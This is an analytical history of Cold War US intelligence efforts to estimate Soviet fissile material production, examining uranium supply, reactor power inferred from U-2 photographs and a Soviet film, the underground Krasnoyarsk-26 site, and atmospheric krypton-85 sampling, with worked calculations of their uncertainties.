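The mid-1949 estimate assumed one reactor instead of two, either of the Hanford type or using heavy water. The calcium figure, which came from shipping records, deserved more weight than this assumption, although it was only an upper limit because some of the calcium could have been stored. The cautious estimate was not far off for the first years. The CIA learned in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, less than half that of a Hanford reactor. Lowenhaupt thought that the more serious mistake was to overlook a note in the plans for a Soviet calcium plant. According to the note, the part of the plant that made the raw material had "the possibility of being doubled", which showed that the Soviets were planning for growth.

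### Uranium ore as an upper limit

Calcium was useful only for reactor fuel, but uranium ore is the starting point for both plutonium and enriched uranium. A country's total supply therefore limits what it can make of the two together. If it uses each ton of uranium once, then

P/y + f·H ≤ U,

where U is the uranium supply in tonnes, P and H are the kilograms of plutonium and weapon-grade uranium produced, y is the plutonium obtained from each tonne of fuel (0.2 to 0.4 kilogram in the 1949 estimate), and f is the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium (about 0.2 tonne).

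When uranium is scarce, its supply limits how much fissile material a country can produce. At the end of the war the Soviets seized about 300 tons of German uranium, enough to load two Hanford-type reactors once with little left over. An analyst who had known that the Soviets had no other uranium could have ruled out a large stockpile for years to come.

By 1954 the supply was much larger. In February the CIA estimated that East German production alone had made 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal available by the end of 1953, and that the Soviet Union and its other satellites might have produced as much again. The reactors in the same estimate, with a total power of about 1,000 megawatts, would have used about 900 to 1,750 tons a year. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 tons would have lasted more than five years.

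Some evidence on ore came from agents who counted trains going from East Germany to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Balthasar Case Reporting Concerned with Soviet Nuclear Developments* reviews one series of these counts, from 1952 to 1955. The same case also produced an ore sample from a plant near Dresden, and it had supported the operations of Heinz Felfe, a West German intelligence officer who was secretly working for the Soviets. The counts could still be accurate, since a double agent needs some true material to be believed, but analysts could not safely treat them as independent evidence.

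The 1961 estimate put the total supply at about 130,000 tonnes of recoverable uranium by the end of 1960, which was more than fissile material production required, according to NonPro Archive. The 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium in the estimate would have taken 15,000 to 17,000 tonnes of natural uranium, about an eighth of the supply. If the Soviets had made three times as much weapon-grade uranium, they would have used at most 50,000 tonnes of natural uranium. The remaining 80,000 tonnes would have been enough for at least 16 tonnes of plutonium, which reactors with a total power of 2,400 megawatts would need about 19 years to make.

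So the ore figure could not have exposed even a threefold error in the estimate of enriched uranium. More accurate train counts would not have helped, because ore no longer limited Soviet output, which now depended on how many reactors and enrichment plants the Soviets had and how hard they ran them. The limit set by ore was even looser than the figure implied, because fuel that has spent a short time in a reactor keeps most of its uranium-235, and the operator can recover the uranium and enrich it.

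### How quickly the information aged

Some of what the Germans knew, such as the locations of sites, stayed useful for years. Lowenhaupt wrote in 1967 that analysts could not have understood later U-2 photographs of the uranium metal and enrichment plants without the German accounts. Knowledge of production rates and equipment became outdated much faster. Most of the scientists lost access to classified work in autumn 1952, but the CIA did not publish its summary of their interviews until January 1957. In 1954 the CIA forecast that total Soviet reactor power would double over roughly the same period, to 2,100–2,400 megawatts.

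Enrichment technology was changing too. The large purchases of nickel mesh stopped abruptly in 1952, which probably meant that the Soviets had stopped making Thiessen's barrier, but the Germans did not know what had replaced it or what had become of the centrifuge. The CIA had heard only a rumour that members of Steenbeck's group, which included the Austrian centrifuge expert Gernot Zippe, had gone on to work on mass production in Leningrad. The calcium records had ended in December 1950, when the Soviets mothballed the Bitterfeld plant after starting to distil their own calcium.

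Some witnesses took much longer to talk. Heinz Barwich had shared a Stalin Prize for his work on Soviet gaseous diffusion. In 1957 he had dinner in Amsterdam with a group of American nuclear experts, but told them he had promised the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret, and they had to change the subject. He defected in September 1964, nine years after leaving the Soviet programme.

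## Reactor power and overhead imagery as measures of plutonium output

The Germans who came home in 1955 had not worked on the reactors that made Soviet plutonium, so they could not say how powerful those reactors were. Analysts had to estimate their power remotely from the heat that a large reactor releases into air or water. From 1957 the CIA had clear aerial photographs of one plutonium site, and satellite photographs followed in the 1960s.

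### From heat to kilograms

The plutonium that a reactor makes in a given period is

M = Q × D × C × g,

where M is the mass of plutonium in grams, Q is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts and D is the number of days. C is the capacity factor, meaning the heat the reactor actually produces as a share of what it would produce at full power without a stop. The last term, g, is the number of grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat.

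Physics largely determines g, which is about 0.95 gram per megawatt-day by Scientific American's figures. Some plutonium splits while the fuel is in the reactor, so operators recover slightly less, and 0.9 is a reasonable value for low-burnup fuel. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts with a capacity factor of 0.8 then makes 1,000 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 262,800 grams, or about 260 kilograms, a year. The table shows the effect of changing each input separately and then all three together.

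| Input | Illustrative range | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 800 to 1,200 megawatts | 210 to 315 kg |
| Capacity factor | 0.6 to 0.9 | 197 to 296 kg |
| Grams per megawatt-day | 0.85 to 0.95 | 248 to 277 kg |
| All three | Lowest values, then highest | 149 to 374 kg |

An error in the reactor's power or capacity factor matters far more than an error in g, the plutonium produced per unit of energy, and neither power nor capacity factor can be seen from outside the building.

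Russia's last three production reactors can be used to test the formula because they kept running long after the Cold War. The reactor at Zheleznogorsk (formerly Krasnoyarsk-26) made 500 kilograms of plutonium a year and the two at Seversk (Tomsk-7) made 1,000 between them, according to *Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule* (2008), an article from the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, which independent American analysts published in 1993, assumed a power of 2,000 megawatts and a capacity factor of 0.8 for each reactor at these two sites. With these values, the formula gives 526 kilograms a year per reactor, very close to Bellona's figure.

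The match may be partly luck. Bellona also reported that the Seversk reactors were running at half power, and two reactors at 1,000 megawatts each could together make no more than about 660 kilograms a year, even if they never stopped. Another Bellona article gives 1.2 tonnes a year for all three reactors, or 400 kilograms each. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the plutonium extracted from these reactors' fuel since 1997 at 15 tons. The reactors shut down between 2008 and 2010, so they ran for roughly 35 reactor-years in that period and made some 430 kilograms a year each. An outsider who assumed 2,000 megawatts and a capacity factor of 0.8 would have overestimated the output of these reactors, which were by then the subject of a US-Russian agreement, by about a fifth.

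### The 1954 power estimate

US analysts had much less to go on in February 1954, when the CIA put total Soviet reactor power at 900 to 1,200 megawatts for 1952 and 1953. In Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviets had built four main reactors at Kyshtym by 1952 and started none elsewhere until 1955. The first had a power of 100 megawatts. If it was still running at that level, the other three had to supply 800 to 1,100 megawatts, or about 270 to 370 each. The Americans had designed the first Hanford reactors for 250 megawatts, so this is a plausible figure for Soviet reactors a few years younger. (A smaller graphite reactor and reactors using heavy water also stood at the site, which would bring the average down a little.)

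Radioactive waste gives an independent check on plutonium output in the earlier years. The Kyshtym complex discharged its waste into the Techa river, and *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* puts the total through 1951 at about 300,000 curies each of strontium-90 and caesium-137. A reactor produces about 3.3 curies of strontium-90 and 3.6 curies of caesium-137 for every gram of plutonium-239, so the discharge corresponds to between 83 and 91 kilograms of plutonium, which the 1993 report rounds to 100. The river received about equal amounts of both isotopes, which suggests that the plant did not keep much of its waste in tanks, since tanks would have held back more strontium than caesium. If it had, the calculation would underestimate plutonium output.

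To make 100 kilograms of plutonium, reactors must produce about 111,000 megawatt-days of heat. A single 100-megawatt reactor does this in three years. Reactors with a total power of 900 to 1,200 megawatts, the CIA's estimate, would make 240 to 320 kilograms in one year at a capacity factor of 0.8. If that estimate was right, Soviet plutonium output in 1952 was two or three times everything the plant had recovered until then. A steep rise is credible, since the larger reactors had only just started and operators let fuel cool for months before reprocessing it. But the CIA applied the same range to the whole period from early 1952, when the fourth reactor was at best just starting. Its estimate was probably too high for the first months and may have been about right by the end of 1953.

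The forecast for 1957 was 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts. Only one more large reactor, the first at Tomsk, had started by the middle of that year. To meet the forecast, the five main reactors would have had to average 420 to 480 megawatts each, so much of the increase would probably have had to come from existing reactors. This is quite possible, because operators can raise a reactor's power by pumping more water through it and improving the fuel. Hanford's B reactor, designed for 250 megawatts, eventually ran at about 2,000 in the same building. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the number of reactors whether the 1957 forecast came true.

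The CIA warned that it did not intend the forecast increase as the maximum the Soviets could achieve, and they soon far exceeded it. Seven more reactors started between 1958 and 1965. At 2,000 megawatts each, the eight reactors in Siberia would have had a total power of 16,000 megawatts. Extending the growth rate in the 1954 forecast to 1965 would have given about 5,000 megawatts for the whole country.

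### The U-2 over Tomsk

Lowenhaupt had wanted photographs of the production sites since the first Soviet test. During the war, analysts had estimated the output of a Czech uranium mine from two sets of aerial photographs taken a year apart, and their accuracy had impressed him. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that he persuaded the Air Force member of JAEIC to propose flying a B-25 bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, refused permission in December 1949.

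The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, made such flights possible from 1956. Analysts still had to know where a site was before sending the plane, because its best photographs, taken from directly above, covered a strip only five miles wide, and Tomsk was at the limit of its range.

Intelligence on Tomsk consisted of a few reports from former prisoners and a fur hat. A German tailor had seen about 12,000 convicts arrive within eight days in spring 1949 to work in a fenced area north of the city, and his Russian supervisor told him it was to be an atomic plant. The hat came from an ethnic German who had lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of slightly enriched uranium on its surface, but no plutonium and no uranium-236, which forms in reactors. Lowenhaupt therefore listed the target as an enrichment plant and centred it on the fenced area the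 tailor had described.

A U-2 photographed the site in clear weather on 21 August 1957. The complex covered about 40 square miles and included an enrichment plant, as the hat had suggested. It also had reactors and an unfinished plant for separating plutonium, which the evidence from the hat could not have ruled out. The mission report listed two reactors, one of which seemed to be in the final stage of construction. In fact, one was already running and the Soviets were building two more.

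Lowenhaupt admits he expected quick answers from overhead photographs. Photo-interpreters and outside consultants needed months, because Soviet engineers had designed the plants from scratch and many buildings had no American equivalent. Even then, analysts could not tell from the photographs how long each plant had been running. In spring 1958 they found a defector who had served in a military construction brigade at Tomsk from July 1955 to February 1956, and he clarified much of the timetable.

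The formula depends on operating time, D, so each month of error in the start date of a 1,000-megawatt reactor changes the estimate by about 22 kilograms of plutonium. The formula also gives only the plutonium that a reactor has made, which may be much more than the amount available for warheads. The Soviets had to store the fuel from the first Tomsk reactor or send it elsewhere because the separation plant was unfinished.

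### Measuring a reactor from a film

The CIA's best measurement of a Soviet reactor combined the U-2 photographs with a Soviet film. At the Geneva conference in September 1958, Soviet delegates described their new Siberian power station and showed a film of it, without giving its location or dimensions. They would not hand over a copy at the time. The CIA asked a group of American reactor engineers to attend, each looking for particular features, and to photograph the screen. Other viewers counted between two and five cooling towers. Lowenhaupt settled the matter by going to the last showing and counting four.

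Frank McKeon, a CIA analyst who had bought equipment for Hanford during the war, counted 2,100 fuel positions from the control panel. He needed one known length to turn the pictures into measurements. He worked out which way an inside wall faced from the sunlight on it, which let him match its windows to the reactor building in the U-2 photographs, which the CIA had already measured. He calculated that the top of the reactor was 37 feet across, with about eight and a half inches between fuel rods. American engineers expected about eight inches for a graphite reactor using natural uranium. A gauge for the control rods ran to 7.5 metres, which gave the height of the core.

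This evidence did not establish the reactor's power, so the analysts estimated it from the turbines. Charles Reeves, who collected Soviet engineering books, searched them until he found a low-pressure turbine from Kharkov that matched the one in the film bolt for bolt. It used 298 tonnes of steam an hour to generate 32 megawatts. Three of them would produce about 100 megawatts of electricity at an efficiency of 14 percent, which implied that the reactor produced about 700 megawatts of heat. Soviet delegates had announced an efficiency of 22 percent. If the CIA had believed them, it would have estimated the heat output at about 450 megawatts.

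But 700 megawatts was the figure for recirculated cooling water, and the CIA's higher figure of 1,700 assumed that the operators discharged it. The gap follows from the heat that cooling water carries away, which is

Q = m × c × ΔT,

where m is the mass of water flowing each second, c is the heat needed to warm it by one degree and ΔT is the rise in temperature. Lowenhaupt gives a flow of about 42,000 gallons, evidently per minute, which is 2.6 tonnes a second. Each degree of warming then carries away about 11 megawatts. Recirculated water returns from the steam generators at something over 100 degrees Celsius and can warm by only another 60 or so before it reaches about 170 degrees. Cold river water can warm by 150 degrees to reach the same temperature, and so removes nearly two and a half times as much heat from the same reactor through the same pumps.

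With a capacity factor of 0.8, the reactor would make about 120 kilograms of plutonium a year at 450 megawatts, 184 at 700 and 447 at 1,700. Lowenhaupt considered that the analysts had deduced the reactor's characteristics with "very great precision indeed". This was fair for its dimensions, but their range for its power, which mattered most to a production estimate, ran from 700 to 1,700 megawatts, a factor of 2.4. An inference about Soviet intentions narrowed that range. Everything about the station suggested to Lowenhaupt that the Soviets had designed it to make plutonium, with a bit of electricity as a by-product. He was probably right. Independent analysts in 1993 used a figure of 2,000 megawatts, which is much closer to his upper figure, although it was also an assumption.

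### What the photographs left out

The U-2 photographs of Tomsk showed a pipe for discharging hot water, so the CIA knew that the reactor could run in the more productive way, but the photographs could not show how often it did. Each one recorded a single moment, and cloud made clear ones scarce. If analysts have eight clear photographs of a reactor from one year and see signs of heat in six, their best guess is that it ran three quarters of the time, but with so few photographs the standard error is about 15 percentage points. For a reactor of 1,000 megawatts, that error alone makes the yearly plutonium output uncertain by about 50 kilograms either way. The reactor might also have been running at only half power when all six photographs were taken.

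Upgrades to existing reactors are harder to see in overhead imagery than new reactors. A new reactor needs a new building, which takes years to construct and stands out in photographs. Raising the power of an old one may require only larger pumps and better fuel, and most of that work happens indoors. An analyst who relies on photographs will therefore tend to miss growth in output that comes from upgrades. The resulting underestimates of annual production accumulate in the estimate of the total plutonium stock.

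The oldest Soviet plutonium site, at Kyshtym, had the worst overhead coverage. Bukharin writes that no aircraft flew over the complex in almost 15 years of operation until Gary Powers did so in a U-2 on 1 May 1960 (Bukharin misdates the flight to 1961). A Soviet missile shot the plane down soon afterwards, so the United States got no pictures from the flight. By then the site's first reactor had been running for about 12 years.

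CORONA, the first American series of photographic satellites, began returning film from orbit a few months later. Satellites could cover the whole country without risking a pilot, and the Soviets could not hide plants of this size from them. But Bukharin credits Soviet secrecy with keeping the United States from learning what went on inside the buildings. Reactor power was even harder to judge at Kyshtym, which used a lake instead of cooling towers, because the heat spread through the water. An ordinary camera could detect the heat mainly in winter, as a patch without ice, and the size of the patch depended on the weather as well as the reactors.

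### Krasnoyarsk-26

At Krasnoyarsk-26, the third plutonium site, overhead imagery could not show even the buildings. The three reactors and the reprocessing plant lie 250 to 300 metres underground beside the Yenisei river (Bellona 2001). Construction began in 1950, and by 1953 more than 27,000 prisoners were working there. The first reactor started in 1958 and the third in 1964.

Reports of excavation pointed to the site years before it produced any plutonium. In early 1951 a defector known as Icarus reported that the Soviets had sent many trainloads of mining equipment there from their uranium company in East Germany. He concluded that they were opening a uranium mine. By 1952 the Soviet interior ministry's annual directory no longer listed any of the administrative centres in the area, so anyone comparing editions could tell roughly where to look. A German prisoner who had worked on the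 site as a builder later passed on rumours of many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels.

The first pictures of the site came by accident from Genetrix, a programme in which the United States released balloons with cameras in 1956 to drift across the Soviet Union. One balloon turned up in the Aleutian Islands in early 1957, about a year old by Gresham's account in a military history magazine, and its film was still good. The film showed a new city of apartment houses, laboratories and machine shops next to a vast mining operation. The CIA made the site a prime target for the U-2 flights that August, but cloud covered it on the day.

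All this evidence concerned digging, and it fitted a mine about as well as a reactor. Lowenhaupt had suspected before the failed flight that the installation might be underground and more complex than a mine, but he still called the target a mining site when he described the flight. The United States had built its production reactors above ground, so analysts could not use them as a model for what reactors inside a mountain would look like from outside. Burr dates the start of plutonium production to 1958, so the heat that the CIA's source felt from the lift shaft in mid-1957 must have come from something other than a reactor, though an analyst might well have taken it as a sign of one.

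The agencies were still undecided in 1961, when their estimate confirmed only Kyshtym and Tomsk as plutonium sites, according to NonPro Archive. Krasnoyarsk-26 had been producing plutonium for about three years by then. Its first reactor would have made about 1.6 tonnes in that time if it had run at 2,000 megawatts from the start, which is unlikely for a new reactor. The agencies may still have counted at least some of this plutonium, because krypton-85 in the air gave them a cross-check that did not depend on finding each reactor.

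By 1965 analysts had correctly identified the Dodonovo site. Bukharin does not record how, but surface construction probably helped. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) describes a fenced corridor about eight and a half nautical miles long beside the river, with railway and utility tunnels leading into the mountain. Two steam plants were built in 1962 and 1963, one of them with pipes running to the utility tunnels, and two 35-kilovolt power lines also served the underground area. Lines of this voltage can supply pumps and ventilation, but they carry far less than the roughly 2,000 megawatts that the Oak Ridge diffusion plants drew. If these lines were the main supply, analysts could rule out a sizable enrichment plant.

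In the same report, the interpreters could not determine what a large factory outside the mountain made, even after years of satellite coverage. The factory had two sections and its own security wall. The interpreters had watched the Soviets add buildings to it through the 1960s and had noted the railway wagons that came and went.

### Output from reactors out of sight

The method that had worked at Tomsk could not be used for Krasnoyarsk-26, where analysts had no reactor building to measure and no film of the interior. The obvious place to look for the reactors' heat was the Yenisei. Bellona mentions emergency discharges of radioactive cooling water into the river and contaminated sediment downstream. But the river carries roughly 3,000 cubic metres of water a second past the site, so three reactors of 2,000 megawatts each would warm it by only about half a degree once their discharge had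 mixed in. An infrared camera could have found the warmer water near the outlet, but an analyst would also have needed its flow rate to convert its temperature into megawatts.

Analysts were left to reason by analogy between plants. Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk-26 belonged to the same generation, and Lowenhaupt called the information from Geneva the key to understanding Soviet plutonium production in general. Independent analysts were still using this approach in 1993, when *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* gave the reactors at both sites the same power and capacity factor. In *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, Diakov (2011) writes that outside estimates of Russian plutonium remain uncertain because they rely on such assumptions about power history.

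If analysts estimated output at Krasnoyarsk-26 by analogy with Tomsk, a wrong assumption about how the Tomsk operators used their cooling water would carry over in full to the three reactors inside the mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26. The lower CIA figure for a Tomsk reactor would give those three reactors a combined output of 0.55 tonne of plutonium a year, the higher figure 1.3 tonnes, and the 1993 assumption 1.6 tonnes.

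## Krypton-85 in the air as a measure of separated plutonium

Analysts could look for krypton-85 from the fuel even though they could not see the reactors inside the mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26. This gas forms when uranium splits and stays in the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts the fuel open and dissolves it. Nearly all of the gas then goes up the stack. An analyst who knows how much krypton-85 the Soviet plants released can estimate how much plutonium those plants separated, without knowing where the reactors stood, how powerful they were or how often they ran.

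### Why krypton-85

American intelligence looked for radioactive xenon before it looked for krypton-85. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, describes how US planes sampled the air over Germany for xenon towards the end of the Second World War. Xenon can reveal a running reactor or a bomb test, but its radioactive isotopes have half-lives of a few days or less and decay before the fuel is reprocessed. Iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, is little better, because filters stop much of it and rain washes out the rest. It also collects in the thyroids of grazing livestock, but testing them is a slow and unreliable way to monitor a reprocessing plant.

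Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.8 years, so most of it remains after any normal period of storage. It is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, and neither ordinary filters nor rain removes it. Fuel containing 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium holds about nine times as much caesium-137 as krypton-85, measured by radioactivity. But in routine operation, a reprocessing plant's filters hold back nearly all the caesium, so the plant emits tens of millions of times more krypton than caesium.

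A plant could capture 99 percent or more of the krypton by cooling the waste gas until the krypton liquefies. Engineers in the United States and Japan have tried this, but no plant has used it routinely. The process is expensive, and ozone can build up in the equipment and explode. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* assumes that the Soviet plants captured no krypton. Managers at Krasnoyarsk-26 claimed to clean 99.9 percent of their gases, but this can only have applied to iodine and particles.

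The air also held very little krypton-85 at first, since nature produces hardly any and large-scale reprocessing began only in 1944, so early releases stood out clearly. Westerly winds carry air around the middle latitudes in a few weeks, and it reaches the tropics in a month or two, but mixing between the hemispheres takes about a year. A sample taken thousands of kilometres from the Soviet Union therefore contains some Soviet krypton, but it also contains American krypton, and laboratories cannot distinguish the two once they have mixed.

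### From a concentration to kilograms

The calculation begins with the concentration in becquerels per cubic metre, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. At standard temperature and pressure the whole atmosphere would fill about 4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. An average concentration of 0.01 becquerel per cubic metre thus corresponds to 40,000 terabecquerels in the atmosphere as a whole (a terabecquerel is a trillion becquerels). About 6 percent of the krypton decays each year, so the plutonium that a country separated in a year is approximately

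P = (A₁ − 0.94 × A₀ − E) / k,

where A₀ and A₁ are the terabecquerels in the atmosphere at the start and end of the year, E is what all other sources released during it, and k is the krypton released for each kilogram of plutonium.

The value of k follows from the physics of fission. About 3 in every 1,000 fissions produce an atom of krypton-85, or about 0.0155 terabecquerel per megawatt-day of heat. A reactor makes about 0.9 gram of plutonium while producing that much heat, so k should be about 17 terabecquerels per kilogram of plutonium. Schoeppner gives the same figure for low-burnup fuel from a heavy-water reactor. For fuel from a Magnox reactor, a British graphite-moderated type, the report lists 110 terabecquerels for 8 kilograms of plutonium after a year's cooling, or about 14 per kilogram.

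Reactor heat and krypton both measure how many atoms have split. Analysts had to estimate the heat reactor by reactor, whereas the krypton in the air gave them a total for all the fuel the Soviets had reprocessed.

Suppose the average concentration rises from 0.10 to 0.12 becquerel per cubic metre in one year. The atmosphere then holds 400,000 terabecquerels at the start and 480,000 at the end. Radioactive decay reduces the original 400,000 to 376,000 over the year, so the year's releases come to about 104,000. If the United States and other countries besides the Soviet Union released 70,000, the Soviet share is 34,000 terabecquerels, which corresponds to 2.0 tonnes of plutonium at 17 terabecquerels per kilogram and 2.4 tonnes at 14.

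### Bluenose, Nomination and Music

The United States tested the idea at its own Hanford plant in 1949, deliberately releasing large quantities of radioactive gas in two trials. Operation Green Run focused mainly on iodine-131, and Operation Bluenose focused mainly on krypton-85. Because the experimenters controlled the releases, they could compare what left the stack with what their instruments detected at a distance.

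Britain supplied many of the early samples. In Operation Nomination, later renamed the Music Programme, the Royal Air Force sent Canberra bombers on secret flights over the Soviet Union. A compressor in each bomb bay, driven by air from the engines, forced outside air into pressure bottles. The crews sent the bottles to laboratories in Britain, which measured the krypton-85. Schoeppner writes that the aircraft were based in Australia, but their range was about 5,800 kilometres, so they could not have reached Soviet territory from there without landing on the way. They must also have used airfields much closer to the Soviet Union.

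The Canberras usually sampled above 6 kilometres. Gas from the ground takes about a week to rise that far and mixes with the surrounding air on the way, so a sample from this height is a fair measure of the krypton-85 that has built up over a wide area. Near the ground, the plume from one busy day at a nearby plant can dominate a sample. Flying high also made the planes harder to shoot down.

Music ended in 1958, when Britain and the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had reached "nuclear sufficiency", meaning a stockpile large enough for virtually any war plan. Sampling continued, first on similar Royal Air Force missions and then on US Air Force U-2 flights well into the 1960s. In the same period, the United States set up sampling units at consulates and other American premises abroad. These stations could run all year without risking a pilot, but they were exposed to local plumes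 that the aircraft avoided. US intelligence used the measurements to estimate cumulative Soviet output in plutonium equivalent and calculated the yearly rate from the growth of that total. According to Bukharin, the American detection system, which collected both bomb debris and gases from nuclear plants, provided important data on Soviet weapons technology.

### How the estimate could go wrong

A laboratory today typically measures krypton-85 with a random error of about 1 percent and a systematic error of about 3 percent. This is very good for a gas so rare that, at a concentration of 0.1 becquerel per cubic metre, the krypton-85 in ten cubic metres of air produces one decay a second. But the yearly calculation takes the difference between two large numbers and then subtracts a third, so small errors in each become large errors in the answer. The table shows the effect of changing one input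 at a time in the example above.

| Assumption | Plutonium at 17 TBq per kg | Plutonium at 14 TBq per kg |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.0 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |
| Concentration at the end of the year 1 percent higher | 2.3 tonnes | 2.8 tonnes |
| Releases outside the Soviet Union 10 percent higher | 1.6 tonnes | 1.9 tonnes |

Analysts can reduce random error by averaging many samples, but the sampling locations also matter. The known reprocessing plants were all in the Northern Hemisphere, and air crosses the equator slowly, so analysts who treated northern samples as a world average would overestimate the total amount of krypton-85.

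Subtracting the krypton from non-Soviet sources was hardest to get right while the Soviet programme was small. In the decade to 1964, the United States made more than six tonnes of plutonium a year, according to figures in Scientific American. A 5 percent error in the krypton from six tonnes equals the krypton from 300 kilograms of Soviet plutonium, which would have been a large share of Soviet output in the early 1950s. Government analysts had an advantage because they could ask the American plants how much fuel they had dissolved and when. They also had to allow for British reprocessing and for bomb tests. A megaton of fission releases about as much krypton-85 as separating a few dozen kilograms of plutonium.

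Estimating plutonium production from krypton-85 requires an assumption about the fuel's burnup. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium fissions, while krypton-85 continues to accumulate. Fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains at least 32 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium at discharge, nearly twice as much as low-burnup production fuel. If the Soviets reprocessed power-reactor fuel, analysts who mistook it for production fuel would estimate almost twice as much plutonium as was actually separated.

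Cooling time has the opposite effect, because krypton-85 decays while the fuel is stored before reprocessing. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* assumes that Soviet production fuel cooled for 120 days, in which only 2 percent of the krypton is lost. After five years, 27 percent is gone, and an analyst who did not know about the delay would underestimate the plutonium by the same proportion.

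Krypton-85 measures only the plutonium that plants have separated, so even a short delay before separation matters when the analyst wants to know how much plutonium exists. If reactors make three tonnes a year and the fuel cools for 120 days, about one tonne is always in fuel that has not yet released its gas. The backlog can be much larger when reactors start before their separation plant is ready, as happened at Tomsk.

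Tritium production causes an error in krypton-based plutonium estimates that better sampling cannot remove. The fissions that supply neutrons for tritium leave as much krypton in the fuel as those that supply neutrons for plutonium. Krypton therefore measures plutonium equivalent, which counts tritium production as if it were plutonium production. If a twentieth of the neutrons that could have made plutonium went to tritium, the estimate would be about 5 percent too high for plutonium alone. The error is greater if the operator makes tritium in a reactor with highly enriched fuel, because reprocessing that fuel releases plenty of krypton but yields hardly any plutonium, since the fuel contains so little uranium-238.

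The total stock is also hard to estimate because krypton-85 decays much faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so almost all the plutonium a country made in 1950 still exists, but only about 12 percent of the krypton-85 its plants released that year was left in 1983. Measurements from the 1980s are therefore a poor guide to output in the early years unless analysts also have earlier measurements. Groups around the world had measured the gas periodically since about 1954.

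### The disagreement of 1961

When Music ended, the two governments thought that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for almost any war. Three years later, the US agencies were less sure. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1961-1966* (August 1961) found too little evidence for a firm estimate of the number and types of Soviet weapons. It judged that the Soviets had enough for massive attacks with their long-range forces, but that the supply of fissile material limited the weapons available to their other air, ground and naval forces. If so, the size of the plutonium stock still mattered a great deal.

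The detailed estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1961), followed in September. According to NonPro Archive, the available evidence in this estimate led to different figures for plutonium equivalent. The archive's summary does not identify the conflicting evidence, but by then the agencies had two main ways to estimate the total. They could add up the output of the reactors they knew about or work back from krypton in the air.

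The two methods could be expected to disagree even if analysts made no mistakes. A sum over known reactors would have left out Krasnoyarsk-26, which the agencies had not yet confirmed as a plutonium site, while the krypton figure would have included its fuel once the Soviets reprocessed it at any plant. This would make the krypton figure higher and would help explain why analysts suspected there were more sites. The backlog of cooling fuel has the opposite effect, because it counts in the reactor figure but not in the krypton figure.

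But the reactor evidence alone could have led two agencies to different estimates, because they could have looked at the same photographs and disagreed about how the operators used the cooling water. The two power levels that Lowenhaupt gives for the Siberian reactor correspond to plutonium outputs that differ by 263 kilograms a year.

Krypton measurements could not easily have settled that argument. Separating the extra 263 kilograms of plutonium would release about 4,000 terabecquerels of krypton-85, which would raise the average concentration in the atmosphere by 0.001 becquerel per cubic metre. That is less than 1 percent of the concentration in the worked example, so it would have been very hard to detect in one year's samples. The effect of several reactors over several years would have been clearer. One side of the disagreement probably relied on krypton measurements, because no other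 method covered the whole country and the agencies had been collecting samples for years, but the published summary does not confirm this.

### An estimate from published measurements

In the mid-1980s three American scientists, Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi, made the calculation without access to secret data. They relied mainly on what they considered the most comprehensive and accurate published measurements, made by a group at a Max Planck institute in Freiburg, West Germany. They subtracted their estimates of the krypton from weapon tests and from reprocessing outside the Soviet Union from the total. They could estimate the American part because the Department of Energy had recently published the heat output of its production reactors since 1951.

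The first result, published in Scientific American, was that through 1984 the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States, whose weapons contained about 100 tonnes of plutonium. If most of the Soviet gas also came from production reactors, the two countries' plutonium stocks were roughly equal. The article added that the Soviet Union by then seemed to be producing plutonium considerably faster than the United States.

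The full report, *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986), describes its Soviet figure as a rough upper bound. It puts the Soviet krypton-85 release through the end of 1983 at about 60 megacuries, plus or minus 10, or 2.2 million terabecquerels (range 1.85 to 2.6 million).

The amount of plutonium this represents depends heavily on how much krypton-85 is assumed to be released per kilogram separated. At 17 terabecquerels per kilogram, the total is about 130 tonnes, and at 14 it is nearly 160. American analysts who updated the estimate in the early 1990s added 26 tonnes for production between 1983 and 1991 to get an upper limit of about 140 tonnes, plus or minus 20. Their result implies some 114 tonnes through 1983, or nearly 20 terabecquerels per kilogram. Totals for the same amount of krypton can differ by more than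 40 tonnes, a wider range than the uncertainty in the krypton estimate produces.

The higher divisor is easier to defend for the Soviet Union of the 1980s, when not all of its krypton came from production fuel. Since 1977 it had also been separating plutonium from power-reactor fuel, for planned breeder reactors rather than weapons, and this fuel released more krypton per kilogram of plutonium. Tritium production added krypton without adding plutonium. Both sources raise an estimate of weapon plutonium, so the published figure was correctly described as an upper bound. The method could not measure the Soviet stock of enriched uranium, because enrichment does not split uranium, and a plant fed with fresh uranium releases no krypton-85.

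### Civilian reprocessing and the rising background

The method worked best when two governments were responsible for most of the krypton in the air and one of them was doing the measuring. It has worked less well since large civilian plants began releasing krypton too. Britain and France began to reprocess power-reactor fuel commercially in the 1960s and 1970s, and atmospheric krypton-85 kept increasing until about 2005, when decay began to offset new releases. Readings at Freiburg show sharp peaks above the background, most of them from the plants at La Hague in France, Sellafield in Britain and, until 1990, Karlsruhe in West Germany.

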